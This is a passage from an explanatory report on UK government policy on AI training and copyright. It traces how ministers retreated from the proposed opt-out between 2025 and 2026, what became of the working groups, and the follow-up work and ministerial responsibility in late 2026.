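Nandy gave a much more optimistic account to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026. She said that "a broad consensus" was forming on what government and industry should each do (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She added that the groups had shown the need for transparency "underpinned by legislation", and that this was "universally understood". Two months later the government reported that only "some participants" in the transparency group had called for regulation, and that its consultation and later talks had found no consensus on how to reach its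 aims.

There appear to be no published minutes, so it is hard to know which account is more accurate. The standards group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The UK government published the terms of reference on 15 December, after all four groups had met, whereas the failed Conservative group had published its terms near the start. Kyle had promised to share the outcome with both Houses, but this amounted to only a few pages in the progress statement and the March report.

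Kendall told the same committee that the groups had completed one round and would meet again in February with more people. There is no public record that they did. The March report describes only the sessions in November and December, although Narayan told an MP on 12 March, according to Parallel Parliament, that the government was still seeking views through both the technical and the parliamentary groups.

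There is also no sign of the interim voluntary arrangements Bryant had mentioned, or of a standard or text that the members had agreed. The taskforce on technical measures does not seem to have existed as a separate body, and the closest equivalent was the single standards session in November. Elsewhere, the Copyright Licensing Agency and two of its member organisations were developing a collective licence for AI training, and an international internet standards body was extending the Robots Exclusion Protocol.

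Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said in December that the government had put "a great deal of onus" on the AI and creative industries to reach a consensus and solve the technical problems. Its reliance on the industries to agree was always the weakness of Bryant's plan. He had told MPs that the most important compromise would be between the two sectors, but the groups had no deadline for an agreement and faced no penalty for failing to reach one.

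The March 2026 report proposed best-practice work that was much the same as what Bryant had assigned to the groups. Ministers also announced another working group, for independent and smaller creative organisations, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*.

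## The retreat from the opt-out and what followed

Besides promising reports and working groups, ministers gradually backed away from the opt-out they had proposed, and MPs struggled to find out how far they had gone. Bryant began by saying that it would go ahead only if copyright owners had technology that worked. Kyle said in May 2025 that the government no longer preferred the opt-out, and Kendall made that official in March 2026. No minister appears to have ruled it out.

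### Bryant's condition

At second reading on 12 February 2025, Whittingdale asked Bryant to promise that ministers would not proceed without a workable technical solution that let copyright owners refuse AI training on their work and have that refusal enforced. Bryant said he "completely and utterly" agreed and that this was "our settled view", as Parallel Parliament records. Whittingdale noted that Kyle had already suggested the same.

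Whittingdale also reminded the House that Bryant had agreed two weeks earlier that no workable opt-out technology was available. The government therefore preferred a policy that it admitted it could not yet introduce. This protected copyright owners for the time being but left ministers to decide what counted as workable.

Bryant was still defending the opt-out on 7 May, when he compared a simple enough version to an opt-in. The comparison is only partly right, because an opt-out still exposes the work of anyone who does nothing, including people who have never heard of the scheme. Even a perfect tool for opting out would not remove that difference unless almost every copyright owner used it.

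### Kyle's concession

Around the same time, a source close to Kyle told the *Observer* that the opt-out was no longer Kyle's preferred option, only one of several under consideration. On 14 May two MPs tried to get Bryant to say so in the Commons. According to Westminster Brief, he told the first that the government had always been consulting on a package, that the package depended on a technical solution, and that ministers were "open-minded". Anneliese Midgley, a Labour MP, then read out the *Observer*'s report and said it meant nothing unless ministers repeated it in Parliament. Bryant said he was afraid he would have to repeat his previous answer.

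He may have had good reason to be careful. Officials were still reading the responses, and a minister who announces a consultation's result before considering them risks a legal challenge. Midgley was also asking him to confirm an anonymous briefing about his boss.

Kyle conceded the point himself in the Commons eight days later, on 22 May. He said he regretted the way the consultation and the Bill had collided, and that naming a preferred option had made it look as if he had taken a side. A Labour backbencher asked him to confirm "once and for all" that the government had abandoned the opt-out. According to Westminster Brief's text, Kyle replied that he had believed opting out could bring both sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case".

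Bryant avoided the word "abandoned" and described only a change in his own view. But he said he had favoured the opt-out because he hoped for a compromise, so he had in effect dropped that preference.

On 3 June, Bryant read Kyle's sentence to the House, saying he wanted "to quote him precisely". According to Westminster Brief, he added that ministers had heard the reaction to their preferred option and still wanted to consider the responses in full. Kyle discussed the subject again on television before the 10 June debate, though MPs generally give more weight to what a minister tells the House. Bryant had declined to announce the retreat when he had the chance, and reported it to the Commons only after Kyle had made it.

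### Why ministers changed their minds

Kyle said the opt-out had failed as a compromise, and the consultation supports this. Creative businesses thought that an exception would devalue their work and that opting out would be impractical. The UK Government later reported that some AI companies and researchers also disliked the opt-out, because other countries had looser rules and they doubted it would attract AI development to Britain.

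In the online survey, 3% of respondents supported the opt-out, or at most about 300 of the 10,110 responses. Creators dominated the survey, but such a small number suggests that the AI industry did not broadly support the government's plan either.

The 3% figure probably did not prompt Kyle's shift in May, because ministers published it only in December, and on 3 June Bryant was still telling MPs that the responses were "much more diverse" than people might presume. Ministers must have had some idea of the mood by then, since many of the responses came from organised letter campaigns, but they had no finished count.

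The House of Lords had also been defeating the government. On 22 May an MP invited Kyle to praise the Lords, suggesting that without their determination he might not have come to the Commons with alternatives. Dinenage counted four defeats by 3 June. The peers seem to have pushed the government to acknowledge the retreat publicly, but they probably did not start it, because the *Observer*'s report came out before most of those defeats. Bryant would not confirm the retreat on 14 May, and Kyle did so only after the Lords had sent the Bill back again.

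The missing technology seems to have affected the timing least. Ministers had known about it in February and still preferred the opt-out. But it made the policy hard to defend, and the European example did not help. EU law already lets copyright owners opt out of commercial text and data mining, and for online works they must do so in a machine-readable form. Whittingdale told the Commons that this "simply does not work". The UK Government was milder in March 2026, saying that courts in several member states had interpreted the rules and a case had gone to the EU's highest court, but that some points remained unclear.

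### Bryant leaves the brief

Bryant was still answering a question for the culture department on 22 July (Bryant, 2025, *Music*). He left both his posts in the early September 2025 reshuffle and became a trade minister in the department Kyle had just moved to lead. Ian Murray, a former Scottish secretary, took over the creative industries and, like Bryant, served in both the culture and technology departments.

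Bryant has since joined the Cabinet as Northern Ireland Secretary and no longer has any responsibility for copyright. Black (2026), in *Chris Bryant appointed as Northern Ireland Secretary*, reported that the appointment was announced on 20 July 2026, after it emerged that Hilary Benn would not continue. The Northern Ireland Office's *The Secretary of State's speech to the British Irish Association Conference* (2026) shows him in the post in September. He still seems to have held it on 26 November, when Emerson (2026), in *‘Irony klaxon’*, compared his political style with that of Mo Mowlam, who had the job in the late 1990s.

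Murray went back to more neutral language. On 24 November, Murray (2025) said in *Publishing* that the impact assessment would cover every option in the consultation, which still included the opt-out. On 7 January, Murray (2026) wrote in *Copyright* that ministers were considering "all options" and would not legislate prematurely. According to Hansard, he also told the Commons that month that the law required an "independent impact assessment", but the Act had given the job to the Secretary of State.

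### Whether the opt-out is dead

On 18 March 2026 Kendall told Parliament that the government no longer had a preferred option. Some commentators described the opt-out as dead or rejected, others as still available. The wording of the report she published that day mostly resolves this disagreement.

The UK Government wrote there that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in the AI industry and in other countries. It did not rule one out. It proposed to gather more evidence and talk to interested groups about "other potential policy approaches".

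It is therefore accurate to say that most respondents rejected the opt-out, but "rejected" overstates what ministers decided. "Dead" may be a fair political forecast, since a minister who revived the plan would face the same opposition and find it harder to defend, but the opt-out formally remains available. The word "broad" also leaves room for a narrower exception. Some respondents, according to the same report, thought exceptions could help universities, researchers and scientists.

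Australia's government announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted a similar commitment from British ministers. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*, the committee asked the government to say clearly that it would not introduce the exception with an opt-out, and to publish a final decision on AI and copyright within a year. The committee thought that mixed messages from ministers had undermined trust and stalled licensing and investment.

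The UK government answered the committee on 15 May 2026 in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026). In August, replying to a petition, it only restated its March position that any change in copyright law must be workable and support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. This is a broader version of the condition Bryant had accepted eighteen months earlier.

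| Date | Speaker | Statement | Status of the opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Bryant | No change without workable technology | Preferred, on a condition |
| 7 May 2025 | Bryant | With a simple system, opt-out would resemble opt-in | Preferred, on a condition |
| Early May 2025 | Source close to Kyle, in the *Observer* | One of several options | No longer preferred, unofficially |
| 14 May 2025 | Bryant | Ministers are "open-minded" | Unclear; the condition remains |
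| 22 May 2025 | Kyle | Opting out could not bring the sides together | No longer preferred, in effect |
| 3 June 2025 | Bryant | Quotes Kyle | No longer preferred, in effect |
| 7 January 2026 | Murray | Considering "all options" | Not ruled out |
| 18 March 2026 | Kendall | No preferred option | No longer preferred, officially |

The government gave up the opt-out between May 2025 and March 2026, and it also backed away from early legislation. When Kyle made his concession, he promised "a comprehensive solution in legislation" and said he would propose it as soon as he could. When Kendall reported, the government had no Bill to offer and said it had to take the time needed to get the policy right. This was a good result for copyright owners who mainly feared a weaker law, but those who wanted help enforcing the existing law were still waiting for it.

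### How the two sides took it

Dinenage later wrote to Murray that the March statement had relieved many people in the creative industries. Campaigners soon returned to transparency. On 29 April the parliamentary petitions site published *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan calling for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own work. Kidron had asked for something close to this a year before. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, enough to oblige the government to reply but far short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate.

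That same month, the Labour peer Baroness Keeley put the case to the new prime minister in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026). The pressure was therefore also coming from the government's own side.

AI developers had less reason to regret losing the opt-out, because some had found it too strict. Many had told the consultation that copyright exceptions would support innovation, and in March they lost the prospect of getting one soon. The large American companies can continue training in the United States, where they argue that "fair use", a flexible defence in copyright law, covers what they do. Courts there may still reject that argument in the more than 70 copyright cases before them.

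Smaller British firms are probably more exposed. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group, told the consultation that many UK start-ups fine-tune models built by others, training them further on specialised material. UK copyright law applies when they do this in Britain.

### The work announced in 2026

Ministers announced four pieces of work instead of a decision on copyright law. *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, a note by the law firm Wiggin on the May response to the Lords committee, describes them as concrete actions for the coming months and gives dates for two. By October, Dinenage had asked Murray what had happened to the four pieces of work.

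| Subject | What ministers promised | What had happened by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas | A consultation in the summer | Not launched |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | A taskforce, with an interim report in the autumn | Dinenage was asking whether the taskforce was being set up and the report was on schedule |
| Creator control and transparency | A review of tools, standards and best practice | Under way in August; not published |
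| Independent creators | A working group for smaller organisations | The government said in August that it was setting one up |

**Digital replicas** are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. The Data (Use and Access) Act already deals with one kind, intimate deepfakes of adults made without their consent. Bryant told MPs in May 2025 that people who created these, or asked others to, would face punishment for the first time. Other uses, such as copying an actor's voice for an advertisement, can fall outside the existing protections. The March report proposed exploring options including a new "personality right", which would give people some control over the use of their likeness.

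Bryant had often listed this subject among those the Lords' amendments left out, so the consultation would have continued part of his plan to legislate "in the round". Equity is petitioning Nandy for such a right in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, and says that tech companies have been taking performers' work and personal data without permission. The government had found some support across industries for stronger protection but no agreement on its form or whom it should cover, which is a reason to consult and makes the missed summer date harder to explain.

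Labelling should have been easier, because respondents broadly agreed that people should be able to tell when AI had generated something, though many wanted lighter rules for work that a person had made with AI's help. Britain has no labelling requirement, but many services already include labelling technology and several countries have introduced rules. Ministers proposed only to develop best practice.

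The review of creator control is the most relevant to the dispute over the Bill because it covers transparency about training data. The government's reply of 27 August 2026 to Phelan's petition gives the fullest account of the review. Officials were considering what information would be useful to creators, what developers could reasonably provide, and how disclosure might support licensing and enforcement. The results would inform "whether there is an appropriate role for government", which could include a legal duty of the kind the petition proposed.

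Ministers had not refused a transparency duty. But Kyle had told the Commons in May 2025 that transparency was "essential and immutable" and the foundation of any solution, and Bryant had said ministers were "fully subscribed" to it. Fifteen months later, the government was asking what role greater transparency could play. Its questions about cost and usefulness are sensible, but the consultation and the transparency working group had already covered them.

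The earlier expert groups had left out many individual authors, musicians and photographers. The promised group for independent creators might correct this. Dinenage also asked what the government was doing to help smaller creators take part in collective licensing.

### Which minister is responsible

Andy Burnham's government made all this harder to follow by breaking up the technology department that Kyle and Kendall had led. In July a select committee chair had written to Kendall about unrelated research matters. Nandy and Reynolds (2026) replied in September that two departments were now responsible for those matters. Nandy's had become the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Jonathan Reynolds led the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

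AI policy had also moved to the Cabinet Office, from which Narayan (2026), still the AI minister, wrote to another committee on 23 September. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but his letter was about AI safety and regulation and did not mention copyright.

Reynolds's department had answered the transparency petition in August, which suggests it was responsible for at least part of copyright policy. Murray was the minister for creative industries in Nandy's department. In Bryant's time, MPs who cared about AI and copyright could at least question one minister who sat in both departments.

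Dinenage wrote to Murray on 13 October 2026. Her committee had taken on digital policy along with Nandy's department, and in *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview published by the authors' collecting society ALCS, she had described the committee's role as holding "the Government's feet to the fire". She first asked which minister or department was now responsible for AI and copyright. She noted that the culture department had said it would work with others on the subject, but that nobody had made clear who was in charge.

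She also asked how the department was ensuring that the government's AI strategy reflected copyright and creators' interests, and when the review of creator control would appear. She wanted answers by 30 October. By early December there appeared to be no published reply.
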